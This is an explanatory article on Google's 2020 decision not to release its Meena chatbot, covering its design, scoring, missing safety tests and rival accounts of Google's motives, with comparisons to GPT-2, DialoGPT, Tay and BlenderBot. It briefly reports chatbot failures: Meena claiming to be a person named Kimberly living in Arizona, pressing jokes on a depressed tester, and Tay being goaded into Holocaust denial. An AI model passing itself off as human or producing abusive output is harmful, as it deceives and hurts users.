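# Google's decision not to release its Meena chatbot, January 2020

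## What Meena was, how it was scored and what Google withheld

Meena was an open-domain chatbot, meant to converse on any subject. Google Research announced it on 28 January 2020. It had 2.6 billion parameters, the numbers in a neural network that training adjusts. By Google's own scoring, it made more sense and gave fewer stock answers than any rival the team tested. Google did not let the public talk to it, citing unsolved problems of safety and bias. Accounts still differ on whether that decision was prudent, needless or mainly commercial.

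Google announced Meena in a blog post, *Towards a Conversational Agent that Can Chat About…Anything* (Adiwardana and Luong, 2020), which addressed release in two sentences near the end. In the first, Google called safety and bias "a key focus area" and said that, given the challenges, "we are not currently releasing an external research demo". A research demo is a hosted page where outsiders can talk to a model without receiving a copy of it. In the second, Google said it was weighing the risks and benefits of releasing the checkpoint, and "may choose to make it available in the coming months" to help research. A checkpoint is a trained model's saved parameters, which anyone who has them can use to run and alter the model.

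In its post, Google ruled out a demo for the time being but left open the possibility of releasing the checkpoint. That order is a little odd, because a company can filter a demo, watch how people use it and switch it off, but it cannot recall a checkpoint once others have copied it. Google also did not name a particular failure in the post or give any test result to show how serious the problems were.

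Google still published a good deal about Meena. The technical paper by Kulshreshtha, Adiwardana and colleagues (2020), *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot*, describes the training data and the design, defines the scoring method and prints pages of sample replies. The team also put transcripts on GitHub of conversations with Meena, with two older chatbots, Mitsuku and XiaoIce, and between pairs of humans. Roller, Dinan and colleagues (2020) at Facebook tried to compare their own work with Meena. Their April paper, *Recipes for building an open-domain chatbot*, noted that Google had not released the model, its fixed set of test prompts or the exact wording of the questions it put to raters. A later survey, *A Roadmap for Big Model* (2022), added the code to the list and complained that no research group could reproduce the results.

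Rebuilding Meena from the description was possible in principle but expensive. *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2021) puts the training run at 1,024 of Google's TPU v3 chips for 30 days, using 232 megawatt-hours of electricity.

Google does not seem to have released the checkpoint, either in the following months or later. In August 2021, *Knowledge-Grounded Dialogue Flow Management for Social Robots and Conversational Agents* reported no known public version. Doğruöz and Skantze (2022), in *How "open" are the conversations with open-domain chatbots?*, used Facebook's chatbot for their experiment because they could not get access to Meena. Google's post has no later note about a release. A GitHub project called *meena chatbot* offers a checkpoint, but it is an unofficial imitation trained on film and television subtitles.

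Daniel Adiwardana, the paper's lead author, is called Daniel De Freitas in later press reports, such as Business Insider's. Google's publication page gives his full name as Daniel De Freitas Adiwardana. Noam Shazeer, whom the press pairs with him, is not an author of the paper, but he appears twice in its acknowledgments, for comments on drafts and for help with the project.

### From social media to a reply

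Google trained Meena on public social media conversations. Each discussion forms a tree, with an opening message, replies to it, and replies to those. Any path down the tree reads as a conversation. The team split these paths into pairs, each consisting of a reply and up to seven turns of context before it.

The researchers removed any message that was very short or very long, contained a link, consisted largely of symbols, came from an account with "bot" in its name, had appeared more than 100 times or mostly repeated the message it answered. They also removed messages that a commercial text classifier flagged as potentially unsafe or offensive. When they removed a message, they removed everything posted beneath it too. That left 867 million pairs, or 341 gigabytes of text and 40 billion words. GPT-2, the text generator that OpenAI had announced in 2019, had 1.5 billion parameters and was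 trained on 40 gigabytes of text.

The network has an encoder, which turns the context into numbers, and a decoder, which uses those numbers to write the reply one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Meena's vocabulary has about 8,000 tokens. Both parts consist of blocks of the Evolved Transformer, a variant of the Transformer (the standard design for language models) that Google found by using a program to evolve and test candidate designs. Meena has one encoder block and 13 decoder blocks because the team found that a stronger decoder improved conversation quality the most. Each part can handle at most 128 tokens, so Meena can't use the start of a long chat.

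Training took 30 days on 2,048 TPU cores, two to a chip. In that time the model went through the whole data set 164 times. Its single objective was to lower perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts the next token. For a context $x$ and a real human reply of $n$ tokens $y_1, \dots, y_n$, perplexity is

$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right)$$

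where $p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Suppose a reply has two tokens and the model gave them probabilities of 0.5 and 0.02. Their geometric mean is 0.1, and the perplexity is one over that, or 10. A model that was certain of every token, and right, would score 1. Meena reached 10.2, so on average it was about as unsure as someone choosing among ten equally likely tokens. The best ordinary Transformer the team trained for the same number of steps got 10.7. Such figures hold only between models with the same vocabulary, since smaller pieces of text are easier to guess.

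A trained model supplies probabilities, and something still has to turn them into a reply. Meena used a method the team called sample-and-rank. The model first gives each possible next token $i$ a raw score $z_i$, and the program converts the scores into probabilities with a setting called temperature, $\tau$:

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/\tau)}$$

A higher temperature makes rare words more likely to be chosen. The program generates 20 complete replies by drawing tokens at random according to the resulting probabilities, then sends the reply to which the model gives the highest probability.

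The paper shows why the randomness helps by comparing answers to the question "Why do you like the ocean?" With beam search, a method that searches systematically for the most likely wording, the same kind of model produced ten answers containing only two ideas. Seven were versions of "I don't like the ocean. I love it." and the other three were "Why don't you like the ocean?" Random sampling produced ten different answers, including one about snorkelling and moving to Hawaii to study marine biology.

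### The scores

Google scored Meena with its own metric, the Sensibleness and Specificity Average (SSA). Crowdworkers, people paid online for small tasks, judged whether each reply made sense and, if so, whether it was specific to the conversation. In the post's example, someone says "I love tennis". The reply "That's nice" makes sense but isn't specific, because it would fit dozens of other remarks. "Me too, I can't get enough of Roger Federer!" meets both criteria. Sensibleness is the share of replies that make sense, specificity is the share that are also specific, and SSA is the simple average of the two.

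The second question is meant to catch evasive answers. The team wrote a toy program, GenericBot, that answers every question with "I don't know" and every statement with "Ok". It scored 70% on sensibleness, ahead of some large neural models (Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues, 2022, *LaMDA*). Its specificity is zero, so its SSA is (70 + 0) / 2 = 35%. Mitsuku, a hand-built chatbot and five-time winner of the Loebner Prize, a contest in passing for human, scored (72 + 40) / 2 = 56%. Humans chatting with each other scored (97 + 75) / 2 = 86%, short of 100% because people also sometimes misunderstand each other or have nothing particular to say.

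The test had two versions, and their scores are not directly comparable. In the static version, each bot wrote the next line for the same fixed openings of one to three turns. In the interactive version, a person chatted with the bot for 14 to 28 turns, starting from "Hi!" and with no set topic, and crowdworkers then rated the bot's side. Humans scored 82% on the static test and 86% on the interactive one. Cleverbot, a long-running web chatbot, scored 44% and 56%. The team guessed that Cleverbot could steer a free chat towards subjects it handled well, and that easy greetings and goodbyes made up a good part of the turns.

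The plan for the interactive test was about 100 conversations per bot, though Cleverbot had 195 and DialoGPT, a Microsoft research model, had 300. The rivals' interactive results were these:

| Chatbot | Sensible | Specific | SSA | Replies rated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mitsuku | 72% | 40% | 56% | 899 |
| Cleverbot | 68% | 45% | 56% | 1,751 |
| DialoGPT | 57% | 39% | 48% | 2,660 |
| XiaoIce | 45% | 17% | 31% | 1,173 |

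The newly trained model, which the paper calls Meena (base), scored 72% on the interactive test. The team then changed how the program picked its words, limiting each choice to the 40 most likely tokens and raising the temperature from 0.88 to 1.0, which raised the score to 74%. In about a third of conversations, the base model began to repeat itself towards the end. One tester who asked about travel got five versions of "I'd love to go to Japan too". The team added a simple rule that discarded any candidate reply sharing a long run of words with an earlier turn, and the score rose to 79%. This version, Meena (full), scored 23 points higher than the best rival and 7 points lower than humans.

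Google gave equal emphasis to a second finding, that lower perplexity went with higher interactive SSA across eight versions of Meena. The R² was 0.93, meaning that perplexity accounted for 93% of the variation in the human ratings. For the static test, it was 0.94. A reliable link would be valuable because a computer can calculate perplexity in moments, while human ratings take time and money. "Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot" suggested that human-level SSA might be within reach if perplexity kept falling, but acknowledged that it was unclear whether the trend would hold. Because all eight versions learned from the same data, the finding provides little evidence about chatbots built in other ways and none about qualities that SSA does not measure.

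### How far to trust them

Seven interactive evaluations of the base model gave consistent scores, with a standard deviation of one percentage point. Individual raters agreed less well. On XiaoIce, where five workers judged each reply and the majority decided, they agreed 77% of the time on whether a reply made sense and 81% on whether it was specific. Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement and is 0 at chance and 1 for unanimity, was 0.54 for sense and 0.40 for specificity. "Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot" calls this agreement fairly strong. It looks moderate at best, though a majority of five is more reliable than any one rater.

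"Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot" acknowledges weak points in the comparison. XiaoIce, Microsoft's Chinese-language chatbot, is designed to keep people company over the long term, and the Mandarin speakers who tried it for Google found that it showed empathy and personality, neither of which SSA rewards. Four of them rated a sample and gave XiaoIce 36%, close to the crowdworkers' 31%. Google tested the version of Mitsuku on the public website, not the one that had competed for the Loebner Prize. The team also had to write its own program for choosing DialoGPT's replies, because Microsoft had not published one.

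The Register's *Google says its latest chatbot is the most human-like ever* (2020) observed that Google had invented the scoring system on which Meena came first. Mitsuku's maker, Pandorabots, made the same complaint, according to VentureBeat's *Pandorabots Bot Battle highlights lack of industrywide metrics for open domain AI*, and also objected that Google could test Mitsuku, which was open to anyone, while Pandorabots could not test Meena. Roller and colleagues pointed out that the people in Meena's published chats were Google employees who knew which bot they were talking to, since some opened with "Hi Meena!"

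The transcripts did allow some outside checking. *Unsupervised Evaluation of Interactive Dialog with DialoGPT* (2020) reports new human ratings of them on eighteen qualities. Meena beat both Mitsuku and the humans on every quality judged reply by reply, but the humans did better when whole conversations were judged. This is decent evidence that Meena's lead over Mitsuku was not just a product of Google's two questions. Doğruöz and Skantze examined what the conversations were about. Both of their annotators classed 44 of the first 50 conversations with Meena as small talk, and 49 of the first 50 between humans. They blamed the set-up, because strangers told to chat about anything will mostly make small talk. Google had shown that Meena was good at small talk with friendly people, which is narrower than conversation on any topic.

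### What SSA leaves out

None of these numbers measure safety. Even a vicious insult would get full marks on SSA if it made sense and was specific to what the other person had said. In a mild example from the paper, Meena (base) answered "You must have read a lot of books" with "Reading's for nerds", which the printed table marks as both sensible and specific.

In another, more uncomfortable conversation printed in the paper, a tester wrote that they were "quite depressed", did not want to talk about it and would like to hear a really lame joke. Meena obliged, then kept returning to a punchline about a scarecrow "outstanding in his field". The paper correctly presents the exchange as an example of repetition, but how a chatbot treats someone who says they are depressed is also a safety question, and SSA does not measure it. Nor does it address whether a bot should pass for a person. In the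 randomly chosen samples, Meena gives its name as Kimberly in one chat and claims in another to live in southern Arizona, where there is "plenty of surfing to be had".

The paper reports no score for safety or bias. The people who chatted with Meena had no instructions to provoke it, and small talk among colleagues is a poor way to find out what a model will say to someone trying to make it misbehave. Thoppilan and colleagues at Google, writing later about Meena's successor, noted that a chatbot can score well on quality and still be unsafe, and they measured safety separately.

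Meena had two safety filters. One was the classifier that had removed offensive messages from the training data. The other ran while Meena was in use and discarded candidate replies that looked sensitive or toxic before anyone saw them. The 79% version had this second filter on throughout its evaluation. The paper does not give the number of replies the filter blocked or the number of bad ones it missed.

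A demo would have kept both filters, but someone with the checkpoint could have run Meena without the second, leaving only whatever protection the cleaned training data gave. Roller and colleagues doubted that cleaning the data is enough, because a model of this type tends to copy the tone of a conversation, and a user can lead it into abuse by being abusive first.

The public transcripts also aren't enough to establish how Meena behaved at its worst, because the team removed "a few potentially sensitive conversations" from the sets before sampling them for the paper. The team didn't say which chatbot had taken part in those conversations or what it had said.

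## Why Google held Meena back: the competing accounts

In January 2020 Google explained its decision in half a sentence about safety and bias. Former employees, executives, competitors and the US Justice Department have since given longer explanations, nearly all of them after November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT and chatbots became big business. By then most of them had an interest in which explanation was believed. Many were also talking about LaMDA, Meena's successor, or about Google's chatbots in general, so little of what they said concerns Meena itself.

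### Not safe or fair enough to show

The best source for the official explanation is Gaurav Nemade, a former product manager who worked on the chatbot until 2020 and co-wrote the Meena paper. He spoke on the record to The Wall Street Journal for a March 2023 story, which also appeared on Fox Business as *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening*. He said the team wanted to release Meena, if only in a limited form, as OpenAI had done with GPT-2, but Google's leadership refused, saying the chatbot did not meet the company's AI Principles on safety and fairness.

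Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, had announced those seven principles in 2018, after employees protested against a Pentagon contract to identify potential drone targets. The principles committed Google to limiting unfair bias, keeping its AI tools accountable to people, and building and testing them for safety. Under such commitments, leaders could hold Meena back for lack of good evidence that it was safe, even without proof that it was dangerous. The paper contains no safety results.

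Nemade has no obvious reason to flatter the executives who turned his team down, which makes him more believable than a company spokesman. But he was recalling the refusal about three years later, and he can only vouch for the reason that leaders gave, which may not have been their only one.

Google's own replies reveal little about why it held Meena back. A spokesman told the Journal that the chatbot had gone through many reviews and that Google had barred wider releases "for various reasons over the years". He also said there was a big gap between a research prototype and a reliable product that people can safely use every day, and that Google had to be more thoughtful than smaller startups. In The Washington Post's May 2023 article *Google shared AI knowledge with the world until ChatGPT caught up*, the spokesperson Brian Gabriel said Google had set up a review process in 2018 and had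 since carried out hundreds of reviews. Google therefore had a procedure for judging Meena by January 2020, but neither statement includes what the reviewers found. The gap between prototype and product is also a weak reason to refuse the limited release the team was asking for.

Meena told a depressed tester repetitive jokes and continued after the tester asked for no more. The tester called the result "borderline creepy but still funny". Kulshreshtha and colleagues treated this as a repetition fault, not a safety finding, and their rule against repeated wording could not help Meena recognise distress. A toxicity filter might not have caught the problem either, because none of the jokes is offensive. The conversation shows what safety concerns a cautious reviewer might have had, but it is not evidence that Google's leaders had it, or anything like it, in mind.

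Zoubin Ghahramani, a vice president of research at Google, gave a similar explanation four weeks before ChatGPT's launch. *Google's scramble to catch up to ChatGPT may be the tech battle* (O'Brien, 2023) reports that he told the Associated Press it would not be responsible for Google to let people "produce stuff en masse without any controls". The timing makes it harder to dismiss the safety argument as an excuse invented after ChatGPT had made Google look slow. But he was speaking almost three years after Meena, and about mass access, which is much more than the Meena team had proposed.

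Pichai defended the delay again on a podcast in April 2026. PPC Land's *Sundar Pichai's candid take on AI search latency and Google's $180bn bet* quotes him as saying that the LaMDA he had seen inside the company was "a lot more toxic at a level". If that is right, Google still had a toxicity problem with a later model, so it is plausible that Meena had one too.

### Too much caution

People who heard Daniel De Freitas (listed as Daniel Adiwardana on the Meena paper) and Noam Shazeer talk about chatbots told the Journal that the two expected the technology to revolutionise how people searched the internet and used computers. They first asked Google to let outside researchers use their chatbot, then tried to get it into Google Assistant, and later asked for a public demo. Executives turned them down several times, at least once over safety and fairness.

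Shazeer also made the case in a memo, predicting that Meena could replace Google's search engine and bring in trillions of dollars, according to unnamed people familiar with the memo. The Journal reported their account in 2024, as relayed by International Business Times' *Google Spends $2.7 Billion To Rehire Star AI Engineer*.

In public Shazeer has been milder. He said in a video interview in January 2023 that the work had "caused a bit of a stir inside of Google" and that he and De Freitas decided they would have more luck with a startup. A few months later he discussed the delay on the *No Priors* podcast, as reported in Business Insider's *A former Google researcher behind a seminal AI paper* (2023). De Freitas had begun the chatbot as a side project with few staff, he said, and recruited "an army of 20% helpers", colleagues who were supposed to give it a fifth of their time and neglected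 their day jobs for it. As for why Google didn't launch, he thought large companies worry about projects "that can say anything" and weigh the risk against what they have to gain. (The article is wrong to say that Google publicly demoed Meena in 2020.)

Shazeer's complaint in these remarks is roughly that Google saw too little to gain. He does not deny that a chatbot might say something awful. He was hardly neutral, since by then he ran the chatbot company Character.AI. He is also a weaker witness to the first refusal than Nemade because, although he had helped with the Meena paper, he joined the project after leaders had rejected the limited release, according to the Journal.

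Google co-founder Sergey Brin has since conceded much of the argument. Speaking at Stanford in December 2025, he said Google had underinvested after its researchers published the Transformer design, and was "too scared to bring it to people because chatbots say dumb things" (Brin, 2025, *Google Origins and AI Futures*). A founder's admission of error carries some weight, but Brin was judging several years of policy in hindsight, and "dumb things" could mean anything from silly answers to abusive ones.

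ChatGPT's success showed that Google had underestimated the demand for chatbots, but not that Meena, a different and much earlier model, would have been safe to release. The team's optimism could even be an argument against release, because the faults of a program that changed how everyone searched would affect hundreds of millions of people.

The argument is stronger for a small trial, which would have put few people at risk and could have supplied the safety evidence that the paper lacked. Google seems to have already accepted some exposure by letting crowdworkers chat with the bot. If they could do that under supervision, it is hard to see why a few dozen researchers could not.

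### Reputation and search revenue

A third group of critics thinks Google was mostly protecting itself. Search advertising supplied most of the nearly $283 billion in revenue that its parent company, Alphabet, earned in 2022. Unnamed people familiar with the company, including current and former employees, told the Journal that executives worried public AI demos might harm that business and Google's reputation. OpenAI was a small company with less to lose, and The Washington Post noted that it also faced less scrutiny.

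This explanation combines two fears that are easily confused. One is that a bad chatbot would embarrass Google, and the other is that people would use a good one instead of a search page full of advertisements.

Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of Google's AI company DeepMind, blamed commercial concerns. He told the Post in May 2023 that Google had not been cautious, but "weren't willing to undermine their existing revenue streams and business models". He had left Google in 2022 and was launching a competing chatbot, Pi, that same week. Two years later, in a podcast interview covered in ITPro's *LaMDA was ChatGPT before ChatGPT*, he said about half the people at Google were sceptics, who objected that LaMDA would never be safe, would always make things up and would undermine search. In this version, the same people had both safety and commercial objections, which seems more plausible for a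 large company than his first account. Both accounts describe a period after Meena.

The Justice Department made the commercial argument in court in October 2023, during its antitrust case over Google's dominance of search. *Google and the government agree that it hid its AI dominance* (Alba and Nylen, 2023) explains that the department had to show harm to consumers, and that deliberately delaying a useful technology would count. The department's lawyers claimed that Google had been far ahead in AI and held back for fear of losing its monopoly. They pointed to how quickly Google released its own AI tools after Microsoft added OpenAI's technology to its search engine, Bing.

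Prabhakar Raghavan, the head of Google's search business, testified that the company had not thought it "quite yet responsible" to put the technology in front of users "because of concerns about factuality and toxicity". He said this in court, but as a senior executive of the defendant. His account also differs a little from what Google wrote in 2020, when Adiwardana and Luong mentioned factuality only as a topic for later work. The difference makes sense if Raghavan was thinking of search, where a wrong answer matters more than it does in small talk, but in that case his testimony is weak evidence about Meena.

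Google's speed in 2023 is good evidence that competition affected how much risk it would take. The Post reported that Google had lowered its bar for launching experimental AI tools to smaller groups. The earlier caution could still have been sincere, because a company can hold a product back over real safety concerns and then change its mind when waiting would mean losing ground to competitors.

For January 2020 in particular, the fear of losing search traffic looks like the weaker half of the explanation. Meena made small talk, and the fixed set of prompts used to test it did not include factual questions, such as how fast a cheetah is, or even simple sums. O'Brien reported in February 2023 that the analyst Dexter Thillien still thought ChatGPT too inaccurate, out of date and expensive to run to be a serious threat to Google's search business. Executives would have had to believe a forecast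 like Shazeer's to see such a threat in Meena. Google also published the chatbot's design and training method in some detail, which would be strange if it were trying to keep a dangerous competitor to its own product off the market.

Fear of embarrassment is a more plausible explanation. According to the Journal, some employees were already worried about chatbots because of Tay, which Microsoft had withdrawn in 2016 after users goaded it into offensive replies. The Journal also connects Google's caution with its disputes with the researcher Timnit Gebru and the engineer Blake Lemoine, but those came after January 2020, so they can't explain the original decision.

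At a conference in October 2025, Pichai said Google's chatbot had not reached a level where "people would have been okay with Google putting out that product", as quoted in NDTV's *We were working on chatbot too*. He was explaining why OpenAI launched first, not why Google withheld Meena, but the remark suggests that the people deciding found it hard to separate quality from Google's reputation.

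### Could anyone check?

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus raised a different objection in February 2020. With no demo available, he said in TechTalks' *Artificial intelligence*, "I don't think we should take it seriously". He had heard that GPT-2 was too dangerous to release, and found it superficial when it came out. He expected Meena to reason poorly and lack any real understanding, even if it could pass for human in conversation.

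Google had published more than Marcus's remark implies. Kulshreshtha and colleagues admitted that they had picked the best conversations for the main text, but they gave the numbers of two so that readers could find the full versions online. Outside researchers later rated the published transcripts and found that Meena did well, which is enough reason to take its small talk seriously.

A transcript is not enough to test Marcus's prediction about reasoning, because readers can't ask the chatbot new questions. In Meena's best-known joke, it told a tester that a cow had studied "bovine sciences" at Harvard, then added that horses go to "Hayvard". The team said it could not find the joke in the training data. Stephen Merity, an AI researcher whom TechTalks also interviewed, thought that many of the gains in such models were closer to an advanced form of memorisation than to intelligence. An outsider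 would have needed the training data, or at least a chance to try similar prompts, to find out whether Meena had made up the joke or adapted one it had seen.

Marcus was questioning Google's claims about quality, and his objection does not explain why the company withheld the model. But it also applies to the claim that Meena was too unsafe to show. Outsiders had to take that claim on trust too, and the transcripts are less help in judging safety because the team had removed some sensitive conversations from them.

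### Where the accounts part

Much of the disagreement is about whether Google was protecting users or itself. An abusive reply in a public demo would have hurt both, so evidence that Meena was toxic fits either motive. Google's willingness to allow a closed trial is better evidence of its motive. Letting a few researchers use a chatbot under agreed rules poses little danger to the public, but a screenshot of a bad reply could still end up in a newspaper. If Google's leaders refused even a closed trial, concern for users explains less of the decision than Google has suggested.

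The Journal's story leaves unclear what the team meant by a limited release, so it is uncertain whether Google's leaders refused to release the checkpoint. They would have had a much better safety reason to refuse that than to refuse a hosted demo for selected researchers, because outsiders could have run the checkpoint without Meena's second safety filter. The date of the refusal is also uncertain. Google was still telling the public in January 2020 that it might release the checkpoint, so leaders either turned the team down later or turned down something else.

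Giving researchers access to Meena would probably have been enough to answer Marcus, and it would have let people try to provoke the chatbot. But it would not have shown how Meena treated lonely, young or distressed people among millions of ordinary users. That gap is a fair reason to delay a public launch, but a weak reason to refuse researchers access.

Google's internal records could settle most of this. The most useful would be the AI Principles review of Meena, including its date, the failures reviewers found and any conditions they set for release. If the team met those conditions and leaders still refused to release it, the safety explanation would be hard to defend. The team's written proposal and the reply to it would show what kind of release Google turned down. Test results from before January 2020 and the conversations the team removed would show how bad Meena's replies could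 get.

The key documents on the commercial side are Shazeer's memo, any answer he received, and any estimate of how a chatbot would affect search advertising. Their dates matter as much as their contents, because a forecast that executives first read in 2021 could not have influenced them in 2020. The Justice Department used witnesses and internal documents at the antitrust trial, but Alba and Nylen describe no documents about Meena.

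## GPT-2's staged release and the chatbots that others released

OpenAI faced a similar choice in February 2019, when it announced GPT-2, and it documented its reasons far better than Google did. The Meena team had wanted a limited release like OpenAI's. Several other companies released chatbots between 2016 and 2022, and their experience gives a rough idea of what might have happened if Google had let the team release Meena.

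### How OpenAI released GPT-2

GPT-2 continues whatever text a user gives it. When OpenAI announced it in *Better language models and their implications* (2019), the company worried that people would use such a program to write misleading news, impersonate others online and mass-produce abusive posts, spam and phishing messages. It therefore withheld the full model, the training data and the training code.

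Press accounts sometimes describe this as a refusal to release GPT-2 at all, but OpenAI published the smallest of its four versions straight away. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019), in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, OpenAI's own report on the process, give these steps:

| 2019 | Version released | Released with it |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million parameters | A paper and code for generating text |
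| May | 355 million | Sample texts from all four versions, part of the training data and a simple detector of GPT-2's writing |
| August | 774 million | The first edition of the report and a template agreement for sharing models |
| November | 1.5 billion | A better detector and an updated report |

OpenAI had no such timetable in February, when it called its decision an experiment and promised to discuss it again in six months. It did not call the process a staged release until May. The term means publishing a model in steps, usually from smaller to larger versions, and studying the effects in between.

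Before the full release, OpenAI gave early access to research groups at Cornell University, the Middlebury Institute of International Studies, the University of Oregon and the University of Texas at Austin. The groups received a copy of the model under a legal agreement, access through a secure interface, or both. Under the template agreement, a partner could not pass the model on or use it commercially, and had to show OpenAI any paper 30 days before submitting it. OpenAI could block publication only on safety grounds.

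The Cornell researchers asked people how credible they found GPT-2's writing. The full model scored 6.91 out of 10, the 774-million-parameter version 6.72 and the 355-million version 6.07. OpenAI cited the small gap between the top two as a reason to release the full model, since anyone who wanted convincing fake news could already get nearly the same quality from the 774-million version, released in August. The Middlebury group trained GPT-2 further on white supremacist, jihadist, Marxist and anarchist writing, and showed that it could then produce propaganda for each cause.

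OpenAI's detector recognised the full model's writing about 95% of the time. The company thought this too low to rely on alone, and had estimated in August that a working detection system would probably need at least 99.9%. Its staff also checked for bias by reading at least 100 continuations of each of several prompts. They found, for example, that GPT-2 usually described "the criminal" as a man.

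OpenAI watched for misuse of GPT-2 on websites and forums with a history of spreading disinformation or organising hate campaigns. Solaiman and colleagues saw some people discussing how to misuse the model, which they attributed to the press coverage, but none seemed capable of doing much. In November OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". This is fairly reassuring about amateurs but much less so about governments, which don't plan propaganda on public forums. Solaiman and colleagues knew of several governments that had experimented with GPT-2 or similar models.

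The main criticism was that anyone with money could build a copy. Jeremy Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, estimated that renting computers for a month's training would cost about $50,000, or perhaps twice that after some trial and error. A state planning to interfere in an election could afford this, but many people trying to defend against such interference could not. Howard still saw some value in a couple of months' warning, and said he didn't know whether OpenAI should release the model.

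Students soon copied GPT-2. One at the Technical University of Munich decided against publishing his version after talking to other researchers, but a pair at Brown University published theirs. One of the pair, Vanya Cohen, argued that OpenAI was slowing work on countermeasures more than it was slowing copying, according to MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019). Other researchers dismissed the staged release as a publicity stunt.

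OpenAI acknowledged from the start that others could reproduce GPT-2, but argued that a delay would limit how many did so at first and give people time to discuss the consequences. Jack Clark, its policy director, said in MIT Technology Review that the field would one day need historical examples of how to handle high-stakes research, and that OpenAI was creating one. Clark's argument is a reasonable case for practicing a careful release, but it would hold even if the delay prevented no harm.

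### GPT-2 and Meena compared

In February 2020, Clark contrasted OpenAI's gradual release of GPT-2 with three other companies' approaches in his newsletter, *Import AI*. Microsoft had withheld an interface for generating text with its chatbot DialoGPT, NVIDIA had talked about its large language model Megatron without releasing any part of it, and Google was trying another approach with Meena. Clark still worked at OpenAI and had co-written the GPT-2 report, so he was hardly a neutral judge of release strategies, but he didn't rank them.

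The two decisions differed as follows:

| | GPT-2 | Meena |
|---|---|---|
| Harm feared | Other people using it to deceive or abuse | "Safety and bias", probably meaning its own offensive or unfair replies |
| What outsiders got at first | The smallest version | A paper and transcripts |
| Schedule | A promise to revisit the decision in six months, then staged release | A possible checkpoint "in the coming months" |
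| Published research on the risk | Studies of credibility, extremist use, detection and bias | None |
| Outcome | Full model public after nine months | No known release |

OpenAI and Google were both vague at first about when they might release their models. OpenAI promised only to discuss the matter again, and Google's hint about the checkpoint was hardly vaguer. But OpenAI released more of GPT-2 in May, August and November, along with some evidence, whereas Google does not seem to have publicly addressed the question again.

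OpenAI and Google also feared different harms, and this difference matters more because it affects which kind of release is dangerous. Someone running a disinformation campaign would want a copy of the model to use freely, so OpenAI had good reason to guard the larger checkpoints. A company can control a chatbot's offensive replies more easily in a demo than after releasing the model. GPT-2 is therefore a better precedent for withholding Meena's checkpoint than for refusing a demo.

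The distinction isn't absolute. OpenAI also mentioned biased and abusive language in its announcement. A chatbot that talks like a person would also be useful to an impersonator, although Adiwardana and Luong did not raise that danger when they announced Meena.

Partnerships like OpenAI's would have suited Google's problem well. Google could have asked outside researchers to provoke Meena and count the bad replies, whereas OpenAI could only guess at what propagandists might do with GPT-2. Google had also tested eight versions of Meena, of varying quality, so it could have released a weaker one first. Solaiman and colleagues warned that such partnerships took a lot of negotiation, but Google had the money to pay lawyers for that work.

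### What happened to other chatbots

Microsoft's chatbot Tay, whose failure in 2016 had worried some people at Google, learned from the people who talked to it on Twitter. Trolls sent it offensive phrases until it began writing its own, including Holocaust denial, and Microsoft apologised.

Meena could not have gone wrong in quite the same way as Tay, because its training had finished. Solaiman and colleagues made this point about GPT-2. A troll could still have drawn bad responses from Meena within a single conversation, but that would not have changed what it said to the next person. Tay is a good argument against giving anonymous crowds an unfiltered chatbot, but it is little evidence about how a filtered trial with chosen testers would go.

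DialoGPT is a closer match to Meena. Microsoft researchers trained it on 147 million exchanges from the discussion site Reddit and published it in November 2019, less than three months before Google announced Meena. They removed replies containing words on a long blocklist and left out forums known for offensive content. In *DialoGPT*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2019) still warned that the model might offend people, reflect historical biases or agree with unethical statements.

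Microsoft released DialoGPT's checkpoint and training code, but held back the code that turns the model's probabilities into replies, "owing to occasional toxic outputs". It also ran an invitation-only demo with toxicity controls. A competent programmer could write a replacement for the missing code, as the Meena team did when it tested DialoGPT.

Microsoft thus put fewer limits on the checkpoint than on the demo, and Google seemed to be considering the same approach. The reason may be that a company is easier to blame for a demo, in which it produces every reply itself. With the checkpoint, Zhang and colleagues left users to write the missing code and stated that inappropriate output did not reflect Microsoft's views. They also argued that release would help safety, because other researchers could study the offensive replies and find ways to prevent them. Google could have made the same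 argument for Meena, though Meena was larger and held a conversation better, so its checkpoint would have been more useful to someone with bad intentions.

### Facebook's open rival

In April 2020, three months after the Meena announcement, Facebook published its BlenderBot chatbot, including the checkpoints and code. Roller and colleagues built it in three sizes, of 90 million, 2.7 billion and 9.4 billion parameters, and roughly copied Meena's design for the middle one. They trained it first on Reddit and then on smaller sets of conversations in which crowdworkers tried to show personality, knowledge and empathy.

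To compare it with Meena, they showed people one conversation with each bot and asked which they would rather talk to at length. The 2.7-billion-parameter version won 75% to 25%, and it won 65% to 35% when people were asked which speaker sounded more human. Another team repeated the test for *LEGOEval* (2021), a toolkit for evaluating chatbots, and got a similar result of 72% to 28% on the first question.

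Much of the lead came from longer replies. Roller and colleagues made BlenderBot write at least 20 tokens per reply, and its replies averaged 21, against Meena's 10. Without that rule, the same model only tied with Meena on the first question and lost 46% to 54% on the second. The comparison also relied on Google's incomplete set of transcripts. Even so, anyone with suitable hardware could now run a chatbot about as good as Meena, so Google's decision to keep its checkpoint private had not kept that level of ability from the public for long.

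Facebook also published the kind of safety figures Google had left out. Its researchers prompted the smallest version with openings from Reddit and ran a safety classifier on the replies. When the model had been trained only on Reddit, the classifier flagged 17.8% of its replies, close to the 18.5% it flagged among human replies to the same openings. The second round of training lowered the model's figure to 9.5%. With openings from politer crowdworker conversations, the figure fell from 12.1% to 1.6%.

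These figures cover only the smallest model, and Roller and colleagues admitted that the classifier makes mistakes. But the figures make Google's concern look reasonable, since Meena was also trained on social media and had no second round of training on politer conversations. They also show that the problem could be measured. Facebook measured it in a modest way and published the model despite the results.

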